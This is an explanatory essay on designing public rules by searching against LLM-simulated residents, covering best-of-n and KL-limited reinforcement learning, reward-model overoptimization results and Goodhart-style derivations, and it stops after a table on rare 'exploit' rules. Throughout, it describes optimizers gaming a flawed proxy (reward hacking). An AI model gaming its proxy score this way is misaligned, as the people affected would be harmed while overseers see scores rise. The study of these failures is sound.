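# How the gap between simulated and true welfare changes as policy search gets stronger

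## Searching for policies against a simulated population

Policy search against a simulated population is a way to design public rules with language models, the programs behind chatbots. One model proposes many candidate rules. A set of artificial people, each a language model playing an invented person, reacts to every candidate, and the search keeps the rules that these people like best or fare best under. Policymakers have some reason to want this, since Li, Das and Shirado (2025), in *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, point out that emergency planners cannot run field experiments on disasters, and that observations of real disasters are scarce and hard to generalize from. They also note that such simulations had rarely been used outside academic demonstrations. Their own simulated graduation crowd, which grew to 13,000 artificial people, did influence a university's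 volunteer training and evacuation procedures, though the university's staff used it to examine their plans and not to forecast which plan would work best.

An automated search goes further by using the score from the artificial people to choose which rule to keep. That score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for real people's welfare, which is harder to measure. A successful search raises the score, but real people may or may not benefit, and whether they do can change as the search gets stronger.

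### A city looks for a cash-benefit rule

Suppose a city wants to pay a cash benefit to its poorer residents out of a fixed budget. It has to settle who qualifies, how much they receive each month, how quickly the payment shrinks as earnings rise, and how often recipients must prove that they still qualify. Thousands of combinations fit the budget. The city asks a language model to propose rules, has 1,000 simulated residents score each one, and wants to end up with the rule under which its real residents will fare best a year later. Each complete rule is a *policy*, meaning a rule that a government or organization could adopt. (Machine-learning papers use the same word for the probabilities with which a system produces its various outputs. A clearer name for those is the optimizer's output distribution.)

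The loop begins when the city's model, the *policy optimizer*, proposes a rule. For example, the rule might pay $500 a month to adults earning under $20,000, reduce the payment by 40 cents for each dollar earned above that, and require new paperwork every six months. There are often far too many possible rules to try them all. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) searches over rules for AI, and one category of harm alone allows more than two billion combinations of options.

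The *simulator* is the set of model-driven residents, each with a prompt that describes a person, such as a 41-year-old bus driver with two children, a retired nurse, or a student who works nights. Every resident reads the rule and scores it from 0 to 100. Some simulators collect behaviour instead of opinions. In *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025), up to a hundred artificial workers choose their working hours under each proposed tax schedule, and a formula calculates utility from income and hours.

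The city then averages the 1,000 marks into one number. It could instead have held a vote, like the simulated referendum on 27 transport policies in *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025), or given more weight to the poor, as Karten and colleagues do when they divide each worker's utility by that worker's income. The resulting number is the policy's *simulated welfare*. We use the narrower term *simulated approval* when the number comes from stated approval or votes, as the city's does.

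Finally, the optimizer can keep the top-scoring rule and discard the rest, or it can learn from the scores so that its next batch has more of what the residents liked. Then the loop repeats. The optimizer can learn without any change to the model itself. In *LLM Economist*, the tax planner's next prompt includes the best tax schedules so far and the welfare they produced. On the platform in *Benchmarking LLMs for Community Governance Simulation with Life-history Narratives* (2026), a report on the simulated residents' answers becomes the starting point for a revised policy.

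*True welfare*, which is measured outside the loop, is how well real people would fare under the policy, by a standard fixed in advance. For the city, this could be the average of a 0-to-100 well-being index a year after the rule takes effect. The standard has to include how much weight each resident gets. If the city cares most about its poorest residents but weights every simulated resident equally, simulated and true welfare will differ even with a flawless simulator. The city can correct this by changing the weights before the search starts. The *gap* is simulated welfare minus true welfare for the selected policy, on a common scale.

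### How hard the search pushes

*Best-of-n sampling* is the simplest search. The optimizer draws n rules independently from the same model, the simulator scores them, and the city keeps the one with the highest score:

selected rule = argmax s(xₖ), over k = 1, …, n

Here s(x) is the simulated welfare of rule x. With n = 1 there is no search, and a larger n reaches further into the upper tail of the scores.

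A search that learns needs another yardstick, and researchers usually measure how far the optimizer's output distribution has moved from where it began. Write p(x) for the probability that the original model proposes rule x, and q(x) for the probability after optimization. The *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) is

KL(q ‖ p) = average of log [q(x) / p(x)], over rules x drawn from q

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A value of zero means nothing has changed. At one nat, the rules the search now produces are about 2.7 times as probable as they were at the start, on a geometric average.

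Best-of-n moves the distribution too, since high-scoring rules come out more often than the model alone would produce them. A common formula for its divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used it to study search against reward models, which are models trained to predict which of two texts a person would prefer. The formula gives about 6 nats for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000, so sixty times as many candidates add only four nats. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is an upper bound and can be far above the actual divergence when the model has few distinct answers to give. If the city's model could propose only 27 rules, all equally likely, then as n grew, best-of-n would almost always select the top rule and the divergence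 would level off at log 27, about 3.3 nats, while the formula's value would keep growing.

Reinforcement learning changes the model. The optimizer proposes a rule and receives its simulated score, and training adjusts the model's internal weights so that high-scoring rules become more probable. Without a limit the model can drift a long way from anything it would originally have written. *KL-constrained reinforcement learning* sets a budget K for that drift, here in the form that Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use:

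maximize the average of s(x) over x drawn from q, subject to KL(q ‖ p) ≤ K

A common variant replaces the hard cap by subtracting from the score a penalty proportional to the KL divergence. Either way, the optimizer trades a higher score against distance from its starting point.

*Search strength* is how hard the optimizer has selected on the simulated score. It can be measured by the number of candidates compared, the KL divergence, or the score reached, but one measure can't always be converted into another. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimization. KL can also grow because a model drifts in directions unrelated to the score. They conclude that KL should not be used to compare different search methods, so a curve with KL on its horizontal axis describes one method at a time.

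### A widening gap and a falling curve

An example with invented numbers shows how these quantities are related. Suppose the city converts its residents' marks to the well-being scale so that simulated and true welfare are equal, on average, for rules the model proposes without any search. The city then runs best-of-n many times for each value of n and averages the results.

| Candidates (n) | KL by the formula (nats) | Simulated welfare | True welfare | Gap |
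|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 60 | 57 | 3 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 67 | 60 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 73 | 58 | 15 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 78 | 53 | 25 |

True welfare peaks at around 100 candidates. This search strength is the *turning point*, and searching past it is *overoptimization*, in which the proxy score (here, simulated welfare) keeps rising while the true value falls. The gap opens well before the turning point, while real residents are still gaining from the search. True welfare is simulated welfare minus the gap, so it falls only when the gap grows faster than simulated welfare. Between 100 and 1,000 candidates, simulated welfare rises by 6 points and the gap by 8, so true welfare falls by 2. A city that could see only simulated welfare would see it rise all the way down the table.

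Researchers can fill in both columns if they use a second model as a stand-in for the truth. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its judgments, and searched for outputs that the smaller models scored highly. The large model's score, called the *gold reward*, can be computed for every candidate, but the city has no equivalent score for its policies.

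### From simulated approval to real welfare

The city's gap has two parts, because approval lies between the simulator and the residents' lives:

gap = (simulated approval − real approval) + (real approval − true welfare)

The left-hand bracket concerns fidelity, or whether real residents would rate the rule as their simulated counterparts did. *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agent* (2026) reviews results from Bisbee and colleagues (2024), who found that language models' survey answers can match broad human averages but vary too little from person to person and shift when the prompt changes. Agreement on average gives the city limited reassurance, because the city will adopt a single rule that its search selected for an unusually high score.

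Simulating a large population reduces only some of this error. If each resident's mark were independently off by about 20 points in a random direction, the average of 1,000 marks would be off by only about 0.6 points. But all 1,000 residents may run on one model. If that model underestimates how many people give up when faced with monthly paperwork, every resident will mark a paperwork-heavy rule too high, and the average will be as wrong as the individual marks. Adding residents does not remove this *common-mode error*, which is error that several judges or simulators make in the same direction on the same candidate.

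The right-hand bracket would remain even if the simulator were perfect, since people can approve of policies that are bad for them. Ghidoni, Immordino and Roberti (2026), in *A Remedy to the Demand for Bad Policy*, tested this in a laboratory experiment with 1,104 participants. Pairs played a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, although both would gain if both cooperated. Some participants could then vote for a tax that fell lightly on cooperating and heavily on refusing. Under the tax, cooperating becomes each player's best choice, and both end up better off even after paying it. Yet 72.5% of those offered the tax voted against it. Many of them expected the other player to keep refusing, so they counted the tax but missed most of its benefit.

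Simulated residents who copied these voters exactly would bring the first bracket to zero and still reject the better policy, so a more faithful simulator of opinion fixes only half of the problem. The experiment does not measure the loss for a real benefit rule, because the game was small, the instructions avoided the word "tax", and opposition to the reform shrank once participants had some experience.

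Evidence from actual elections is disputed. Neil Malhotra and a co-author compared disaster spending with election returns and found that voters reward the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparedness beforehand. Yet they estimate that a dollar of preparedness prevents about $15 of later damage. A 2035 Initiative policy brief, *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, argues that voters want preparedness funding more than earlier work suggested. If the brief is right, part of the apparent gap between approval and welfare in this case came from researchers misreading what voters want.

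A simulator can track behaviour instead of asking for approval, as the one with artificial workers does. Its welfare estimates can still be wrong, because real people may not behave as the simulated ones do and the utility formula may not capture how well people fare.

### Why true welfare is rarely seen

A city can score 1,000 rules in simulation, but it will adopt only one. The other 999 never produce a real outcome, though some of them might have served residents better.

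Measuring the outcome of an adopted rule is slow and expensive. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports on a randomized trial that paid 1,000 low-income American adults $1,000 a month for three years and a control group of 2,000 people $50 a month. The payments alone came to nearly $40 million, and the trial compared only two payment levels, while even a modest search compares hundreds of rules.

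The date of measurement also matters. Miller and colleagues found large improvements in stress and food security that did not last, and in Route Fifty's *Guaranteed income programs might improve people's lives, but not their health* (2024), Miller says the stress improvements ended after the first year. The city's standard is well-being at twelve months, which is close to that point. A survey at six months could record a benefit that a survey at two years would miss, which is a good reason to fix the date before anyone sees results.

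Even after the year-end survey, the city knows only how its residents fared under the rule they got, not how they would have fared that year under the runner-up. If well-being rose by three points, some of the rise may have come from a better job market. A randomized trial provides part of the missing comparison, since its control group shows roughly what would have happened without the larger payment. But it covers only the few rules in the trial and gives only group averages. Any such measurement of true quality from outside the simulator can serve as an *anchor*, a reference point for estimating the simulator's error. The city will have few anchors, and most will be for rules similar to those it already uses.

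### Optimizer and simulator from the same stock

The easiest arrangement for the city is to use one language model for everything. Karten and colleagues used the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as both the planner and the workers in their experiments. An optimizer and a simulator have a *shared lineage* when they descend from the same base model, model family or training data. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes degrees of relatedness between a model that writes training data and a model that judges the results. The two can be the same model, one can inherit from the other through further training or through training on its outputs, or they can belong to one family, such as different sizes or versions of GPT, with similar architecture and much of their training data in common. A policy optimizer and a simulator can be related in any of these ways, and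 the effects may differ. If the city's model misjudges paperwork when it simulates residents, it may also misjudge it when writing rules, and so keep proposing rules that the simulated residents overrate.

The city therefore needs to know whether true welfare keeps rising, levels off or turns down as the search gets stronger. It also needs to know whether shared lineage makes the downturn come earlier, so that a search that would have been safe with an unrelated simulator goes too far with a related one. No experiment appears to have varied lineage while also measuring the welfare of real people, so an answer has to draw on related settings and on derivation. The city also has to work out how to measure either effect when it will hardly ever observe true welfare.

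## How true reward has been measured to change with search

Researchers have plotted how true reward changes with search strength for chatbot answers, using gold reward as the equivalent of true welfare. No city can plot this curve for its own policies. The setting is related but different, because the candidates are pieces of text and there is no simulated population. The experiments record both proxy and gold scores at every search strength, so researchers can locate the point where gold reward starts to fall.

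### A gold model in place of people

Gao and colleagues built their experiment from OpenAI's GPT-3 language models. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the gold model. OpenAI had trained it on human judgments for an earlier system, InstructGPT. A language model answered each prompt twice and the gold model marked the better answer, which produced 100,000 comparisons. The researchers set aside a tenth for testing and trained proxy reward models on the rest, at sizes from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

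A separate model with 1.2 billion parameters then wrote the answers. To raise their proxy scores, some runs used best-of-n sampling and others used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common form of reinforcement learning that adjusts the answering model in small steps. The gold model scored the results, but neither method used those scores. Labels from human judges would have cost too much, because the effects are small and the curve has many points.

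On the gold scale, zero is the average score of answers before any search, and one unit is one standard deviation. As the search got stronger, the average gold reward rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

Scores for single prompts changed much less smoothly. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 candidates, a search against a proxy with 12 million parameters selected "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 candidates, it selected an answer about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. With 30,000 candidates, it selected an answer about potholes with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The hump appears only in the average over many prompts. A city that searches once for one benefit rule is in the same position as a single prompt, so even if it knew the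 curve perfectly, it would know only how searches of that strength turn out on average.

The experiment also covers only part of the city's problem, because it measures the gap between a proxy and the judge that labelled its training data, but not the gap between that judge's labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues add that their reward models may be too closely correlated with one another for the results to apply to human judges.

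### Two formulas and where they peak

Write d for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized output distribution and the original one. The square root is natural because, for small changes, KL behaves like a squared distance. Gao and colleagues found that two short formulas described average gold reward R:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

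The coefficient α governs the gain from search, and β how strongly the curve bends down. Both depend on the method and the proxy, so an α from one formula cannot be used in the other.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000. It then predicted gold reward well when they extended the search to as many as 60,000 candidates. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, which an actual reward curve cannot have, but a version without this defect extrapolated worse.

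The turning points follow from setting the slope to zero. For best-of-n, the slope of αd − βd² is α − 2βd, so

d* = α / 2β, with gold reward R* = α² / 4β

For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, which gives

d* = exp(α/β − 1), with gold reward R* = βd*

For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold reward under reinforcement learning would peak at 1.8, when d is about 4.5, or 20 nats.

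For best-of-n, the formula KL = log n − (n−1)/n converts d into a number of candidates. Suppose a proxy has α = 1 and β = 0.25 (invented values). Gold reward then peaks at 1.00 when d = 2, which is 4 nats or about 147 candidates. If β is 0.30 instead, gold reward peaks at 0.83 when d = 1.67, or about 43 candidates.

| Candidates (n) | KL (nats) | d | Gold reward, β = 0.25 | Gold reward, β = 0.30 |
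|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 0.16 |

Raising β from 0.25 to 0.30 cuts the best number of candidates from 147 to 43. But the curve is nearly flat around its peak, so someone who stopped at 147 when β was really 0.30 would lose only 0.03. Going on to 10,000 would lose 0.43, about half the possible gain. If the city's curve had this shape, an estimate of the turning point to within a factor of about three would be enough.

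Larger proxies did better. Both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the proxy's parameter count. In reinforcement learning, the same α fit all proxy sizes, while β fell as the proxy grew, so the peak came later and was higher. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than guessing. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't change gold reward, but training on four times as many different comparisons improved it substantially.

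The proxy score was harder to predict than the gold score. It grew almost in proportion to d, but no formula fitted it well, and the fitted curves underestimated it at high KL. This is a difficulty for a city, which would see only the proxy score.

### Why equal KL does not mean equal search

Reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n because each step starts from the model the previous step produced, so the changes accumulate. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Best-of-n leaves the answering model unchanged and picks among its outputs, so KL grows only with the logarithm of n. However, a small change in the right direction could alter behaviour a great deal while adding almost no KL.

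In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a small answering model with PPO and found that gold reward collapsed beyond about 200 nats. By the usual formula, best-of-n search would need around 10⁸⁷ candidates to reach 200 nats.

In theory, best-of-n and PPO can be compared at equal KL. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) pairs best-of-n with an ideal optimizer that has a KL budget K, setting n = e^K. PPO uses more KL than this ideal optimizer because of the path its training takes.

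When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL, the curves for best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike, though not identical. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores but later reached a higher gold peak. For the city, this means that two search methods are easier to compare by the simulated welfare they reach than by their KL, provided that both use the same simulator.

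### What a KL penalty does

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes a penalty on KL distance from a reference model as the most popular way to limit drift when training chatbots on human feedback, used in most implementations as of 2026. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a penalized run drifted until further gains in proxy reward no longer outweighed the added penalty, then settled. Its gold reward matched that of an unpenalized run at the same KL distance, so Gao and colleagues compare the penalty to stopping the unpenalized run early. The penalized run had a higher proxy reward at that distance, so the gap between its proxy and gold reward was wider. They caution that the result may depend heavily on training settings.

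Stopping early still helps if it happens near the turning point, but the KL penalty doesn't show where that point is. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the related criticism that a KL limit reduces the damage from a bad proxy without improving the proxy. It also notes that some recent large training runs have succeeded without a KL penalty, though its example used rule-based rewards for reasoning tasks, not a learned model of human preferences.

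Keeping the search close to the reward model's training data may work better than keeping it close to the starting model. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), gold reward under a KL penalty rose only while the policy stayed close to the starting model, and fell at larger KL. A method that confined the search to the kinds of answers the reward model was trained on avoided that fall. The equivalent for the city would be to stay near rules on which it has checked the simulator, which may not be the rules its language model proposes first.

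### The size of the answering model

Gao and colleagues tested whether a more capable optimizer finds a proxy's weaknesses sooner by replacing the 1.2-billion-parameter answering model with one of 6 billion. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both models, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The larger model wrote better answers from the start and gained less from the search. These results are weak evidence about today's optimizers, because they tested only two sizes and neither model was capable enough to manipulate its proxy deliberately.

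A later paper, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), trained larger models, of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, on medical prompts. The small model GPT-4o-mini was the judge during training, and a panel of three much stronger models was the reference. Models of all three sizes got similar scores from the training judge, and the larger ones scored higher with the panel. But at each size, picking the final model by the training judge's score lost between 0.45% and 1.81% of the peak panel score. These losses are small and concern a different kind of proxy, but they make it unlikely that the divergence is limited to small models.

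### The same hump with other training methods

Direct alignment methods skip the separate reward model and train the answering model directly on preference data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested three of these methods on a summarization task, with GPT-4 judging how often a model's summary beat the one in the dataset. Win rates again rose and then fell as KL increased. Under loose KL limits, many runs peaked after only a quarter of a pass through the data.

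The reinforcement-learning formula from Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates, but a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well, so the hump shape is better established than the exact formula. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, deteriorated almost at once, while the largest, with 6.9 billion, held up better. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the weak effect of size described above, because in direct alignment the same model is both the policy and the implicit reward model, so making the policy larger also makes the reward model larger.

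Language models that write out a verdict resemble simulated residents more closely than reward models that output a number do. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used such judges to train story-writing models and treated a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes as the gold standard. It measured search strength in training steps and quality in Elo, the rating system used in chess. With one judge that reasoned before giving its verdict, gold Elo rose to 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460. With a judge of the same size that answered without reasoning, gold Elo peaked at 961.

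The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of human-written stories, but the non-reasoning judges gave the higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. The city could likewise find that a simulator does well on a fixed set of past survey questions but is still the worse one to search against.

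### How much search the human data can support

A proxy learns about people from a limited amount of data, and Aouad and colleagues asked how much search that data can support. Their law, published in September 2026, gives the highest gain over an unoptimized answer:

peak gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

Here M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL budget.

The model treats the gold rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Moving K nats away from the starting distribution can then raise the average gold reward by at most σ√(2K), however good the proxy. The amount of comparison data sets a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and only some fraction p of these are relevant to a new prompt. Choosing any other answer gains nothing on average, because the comparisons give no information about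 it. The best of about 2pM draws from a normal distribution lies at most about σ√(2 log 2pM) above the mean. The lower of the two limits applies.

The data limit rises very slowly with the number of comparisons. If every answer is relevant, 10,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most about 4.4 standard deviations, and 100,000 allow about 4.9. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons can get within a factor of about √2 of the limit when both M and K are large.

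Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model from the Llama family to label answers written by a Qwen model. They trained Qwen proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then scored 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, tried best-of-N at many values of N up to 8,192 (about 8 nats), and recorded each proxy's highest average gold reward.

For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain and a line in log M explained 99.0%, so the two fit almost equally well. Lines in √M and in M explained only 80.3% and 57.1%. When the researchers added enough noise to change a third of the labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than √log M did. The square root had a clearer advantage with the larger proxies. Replacing best-of-N with a reweighting of the 8,192 answers that approximates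 ideal KL-limited reinforcement learning gave nearly the same fits.

The theory implies that the KL budget K should grow like log(pM), where M is the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats. A smaller budget underuses the data, and a larger one risks overoptimization. For best-of-n, KL is close to log n − 1, so the rule, taken literally, allows n to grow in proportion to M. A cautious reader might let n grow only in proportion to √M, because the gain that Aouad and colleagues can guarantee depends on log(p√M).

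The law describes how high true reward peaks but does not cover what happens after the peak. In the proof, the proxy scores each answer at its expected gold reward given the comparisons. Proxy and gold reward therefore agree on average however strong the search is, and true reward levels off without falling. Trained proxies are not that well calibrated, and true reward can fall under strong search. Aouad and colleagues have not tested the law with human judgments or with a model trained by reinforcement learning.

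### What M would be for a simulated city

A simulator could learn from human data the way a proxy does. The city might show real residents pairs of benefit rules, record which they prefer, and adjust the simulated residents until they make the same choices. M would be the number of pairs compared. This is only an analogy, because nobody has fitted the law to simulated populations.

Counting the people surveyed would overstate M. If 1,000 residents compare the same two rules, the city learns precisely which one they prefer, but it still has only one pair. The comparisons also need to be relevant. A thousand comparisons of parking charges would add little to what the simulator can predict about paperwork, which the theory would express as a small p. Suppose the city had 200 comparisons of benefit rules, all of them relevant. Taken literally, the rule would give a budget of K = log 200, or 5.3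 nats, which best-of-n reaches at about 540 candidates. If only a tenth were relevant, the budget would be 3 nats and the number of candidates about 54. The theory determines how the budget should grow but not its exact level, so these figures only illustrate how quickly the search must shrink when fewer comparisons are relevant.

A language model also brings knowledge from its original training, so a simulator, unlike the theory's proxy, knows something before it sees any local data. That knowledge may include errors that the local comparisons must correct. Small or noisy data can be harmful. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found that best-of-n overoptimization was more pronounced when proxies had less data or noisier labels. In some of its runs, true reward fell from the start, so the turning point was at a single candidate.

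Comparisons of which rules people prefer would calibrate only simulated approval. To calibrate for true welfare, the city would need pairs of rules whose effects had been measured. The guaranteed-income trial described earlier took time and money but compared only two payment levels, so it would provide just one pair. M for welfare will therefore usually be very small.

The theory assumes that the comparisons are chosen before the search begins. The city could instead stop partway, ask residents about the rules that the search has found, recalibrate the simulator and carry on. Gao and colleagues worked out what their reinforcement-learning formula implies if a search of total length d takes place in k equal rounds, each with a fresh proxy:

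R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Setting the slope to zero shows that the peak is at k times its former distance and k times its former height. This assumes that every new proxy has the same coefficients as the first and that the distances covered in each round add up.

Wolf and colleagues tested repeated rounds, with new labels on 1,000 prompts each time. Four rounds greatly narrowed the gap, but the gains shrank after the third round and a little overoptimization remained. The best procedure trained each new proxy on all the labels so far and restarted the answering model from its original state. Continuing from the previous round's model did worse because an overoptimized model was hard to repair. A city following this example would keep all its residents' answers and begin each new search from its original pool of proposals.

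### Measuring search when the candidates are policies

Calculating KL requires the probability of each candidate before and after the search. A language model assigns a probability to every text it writes, although two texts may describe the same tax schedule. The probabilities are also known when a program draws schedules at random from a list. Genetic search keeps the best schedules in a population, mixes and mutates them to make the next generation, and repeats. The probability that this process would produce a particular schedule is usually hard to calculate.

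When a search scores candidates and keeps the best, the number of candidates scored is the simplest measure of its strength. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) proves that the best of n independent draws beats a fresh random draw with probability n/(n+1), as long as ties are negligible. The best of 99 candidates therefore sits, on average, at the boundary of the top 1%.

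The count can still be converted to KL if repeats are rare. Beirami and colleagues show that the usual formula is too high by at most 2n(n−1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely single candidate. If no schedule has more than a one-in-a-million chance of being drawn, the error is at most 0.02 nats at n = 100. At n = 1,000 the bound is about 2 nats, which is too loose to show that the formula is accurate.

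The number of candidates scored is a misleading measure of search strength when later candidates depend on earlier scores. A genetic search with 50 schedules in each of 40 generations scores 2,000 candidates, the same number as a best-of-2,000 search. But each generation descends from the winners of the last, so the final schedule may have a simulated score that only one random draw in a million would match. A plot against the number of candidates would put both searches at the same point on the horizontal axis, even though the genetic search applied much stronger selection.

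The quantile selected, meaning the chosen candidate's position in the original distribution of scores, corrects for this. The city could draw 10,000 schedules at random, score them, and count how many beat the one it selected. If five do, the selected schedule is in the top 0.05%, about where a best-of-2,000 search ends up on average. If none do, the sample is too small to place the selected schedule, and its simulated score is the better measure.

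Another search method, *quantilization*, draws at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution instead of taking the highest scorer. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a formal definition. Each remaining candidate becomes 1/q times as probable, so if scores have no ties, the KL divergence from the base distribution is log(1/q), or 4.6 nats for the top 1%. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the method as "optimizing less hard" and warns that tightening the selection can seem to improve results until they suddenly fail.

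A quantile also depends on the base distribution. If the city draws schedules uniformly from everything its budget allows, many will be absurd, with payments that jump up and down as earnings rise, and a schedule may need to be little more than sensible to reach the top 1%. If a language model has already filtered out the absurd schedules, reaching the top 1% of the rest is much harder. The same quantile in two studies therefore represents equally strong search only if both used the same base distribution.

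## Why true welfare keeps rising, levels off or falls

The fitted curves show that true reward can fall as search gets stronger, but not why. If the simulator scored every rule perfectly, best-of-n could only help, so the simulator's errors must cause the fall. The outcome depends on how large the errors become among the highest-scoring rules and whether they occur mostly on bad ones. The answers here come mainly from derivation, illustrated with invented numbers for the city.

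### Ordinary error makes the winner disappoint

Let W be the true welfare of a rule that the city's model proposes, E the simulator's error on that rule, and S = W + E its simulated welfare. Zero on each scale is the average over rules proposed without any search. Suppose W and E are jointly Gaussian, which means that each follows a bell curve and so does any weighted sum of the two. The average true welfare of rules with a given score is then proportional to the score:

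average of W at score S = S × (Var W + Cov(W,E)) / Var S

Here Var S = Var W + Var E + 2Cov(W,E). Best-of-n selects the highest score, which on average equals SD(S) × m(n), where m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. Putting the two together gives

average true welfare = m(n) × (Var W + Cov(W,E)) / SD(S)

If W and E both have variance 1 and no covariance, SD(S) is √2. The selected rule then has an average simulated welfare of √2 × m(n) and an average true welfare of m(n)/√2.

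| Candidates (n) | m(n) | Simulated welfare | True welfare | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 2.72 |

Half of every apparent gain is error. Since m(n) has no upper limit, the gap has none either, but true welfare never falls. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. Even if the estimate for each option is right on average, the option with the highest estimate probably ranks first partly through luck, so it tends to turn out worse than estimated. The city would get less than the simulator predicted, but it would still gain from searching, and gain more from searching harder.

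*Goodhart's law* is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* describes this random-error version as seemingly the easiest to beat, using Bayes' rule. In the example, the city would halve the winning score. That corrects the forecast, but the same rule still ranks first unless the city knows that some rules have noisier scores than others.

Under the formula, true welfare falls only when Cov(W,E) is below −Var W. Each extra point of true welfare then comes with an error that is, on average, more than a point lower, so better rules tend to score lower. In that case, true welfare falls from the second candidate onward. Whatever the covariance, true welfare cannot rise and then fall, because the formula multiplies m(n) by a constant.

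Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, studied this Gaussian case with covariance. They assume that true value varies more than the error does, which rules out a fall in true value. They also prove that the correlation between score and true value shrinks towards zero among the top scorers, even while true value keeps rising. In the example above, the correlation is 0.71 across all rules but only about 0.30 among the top 1%. A city that tested its simulator only on the top-scoring rules could conclude that the simulator was nearly useless, even though a stronger search would still help.

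Gao and colleagues used a version of this model to interpret their results. If independent Gaussian noise were the only problem, gold reward would rise whenever the proxy score did. In their experiments, gold reward eventually fell, so they concluded that the noise had a different distribution or that something else was also going wrong.

### One bad rule in 500

A turning point appears once the model includes a few rules that the simulator badly overrates. Suppose one proposed rule in 500 promises a large payment but cancels it for good after a single late form. The rule scores well in the simulation because simulated residents never file late, but many real residents would lose the money. We call such a rule an *exploit*.

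Assume that each candidate independently has a probability p = 1/500 of being an exploit, and that all other rules follow the unit-variance model above. An exploit has a simulated score of 8, which is more than five standard deviations above average and beats practically every ordinary rule. Its true welfare is −2. The search selects an exploit whenever it draws at least one, so

average true welfare = (1 − p)ⁿ × m(n)/√2 − 2 × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]

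| Candidates (n) | Chance of drawing an exploit | Simulated welfare | True welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 2.29 | 1.03 |
| 40 | 8% | 3.44 | 1.26 |
| 100 | 18% | 4.35 | 1.09 |
| 500 | 63% | 6.64 | −0.48 |
| 1,000 | 86% | 7.54 | −1.42 |
| 10,000 | 100% | 8.00 | −2.00 |

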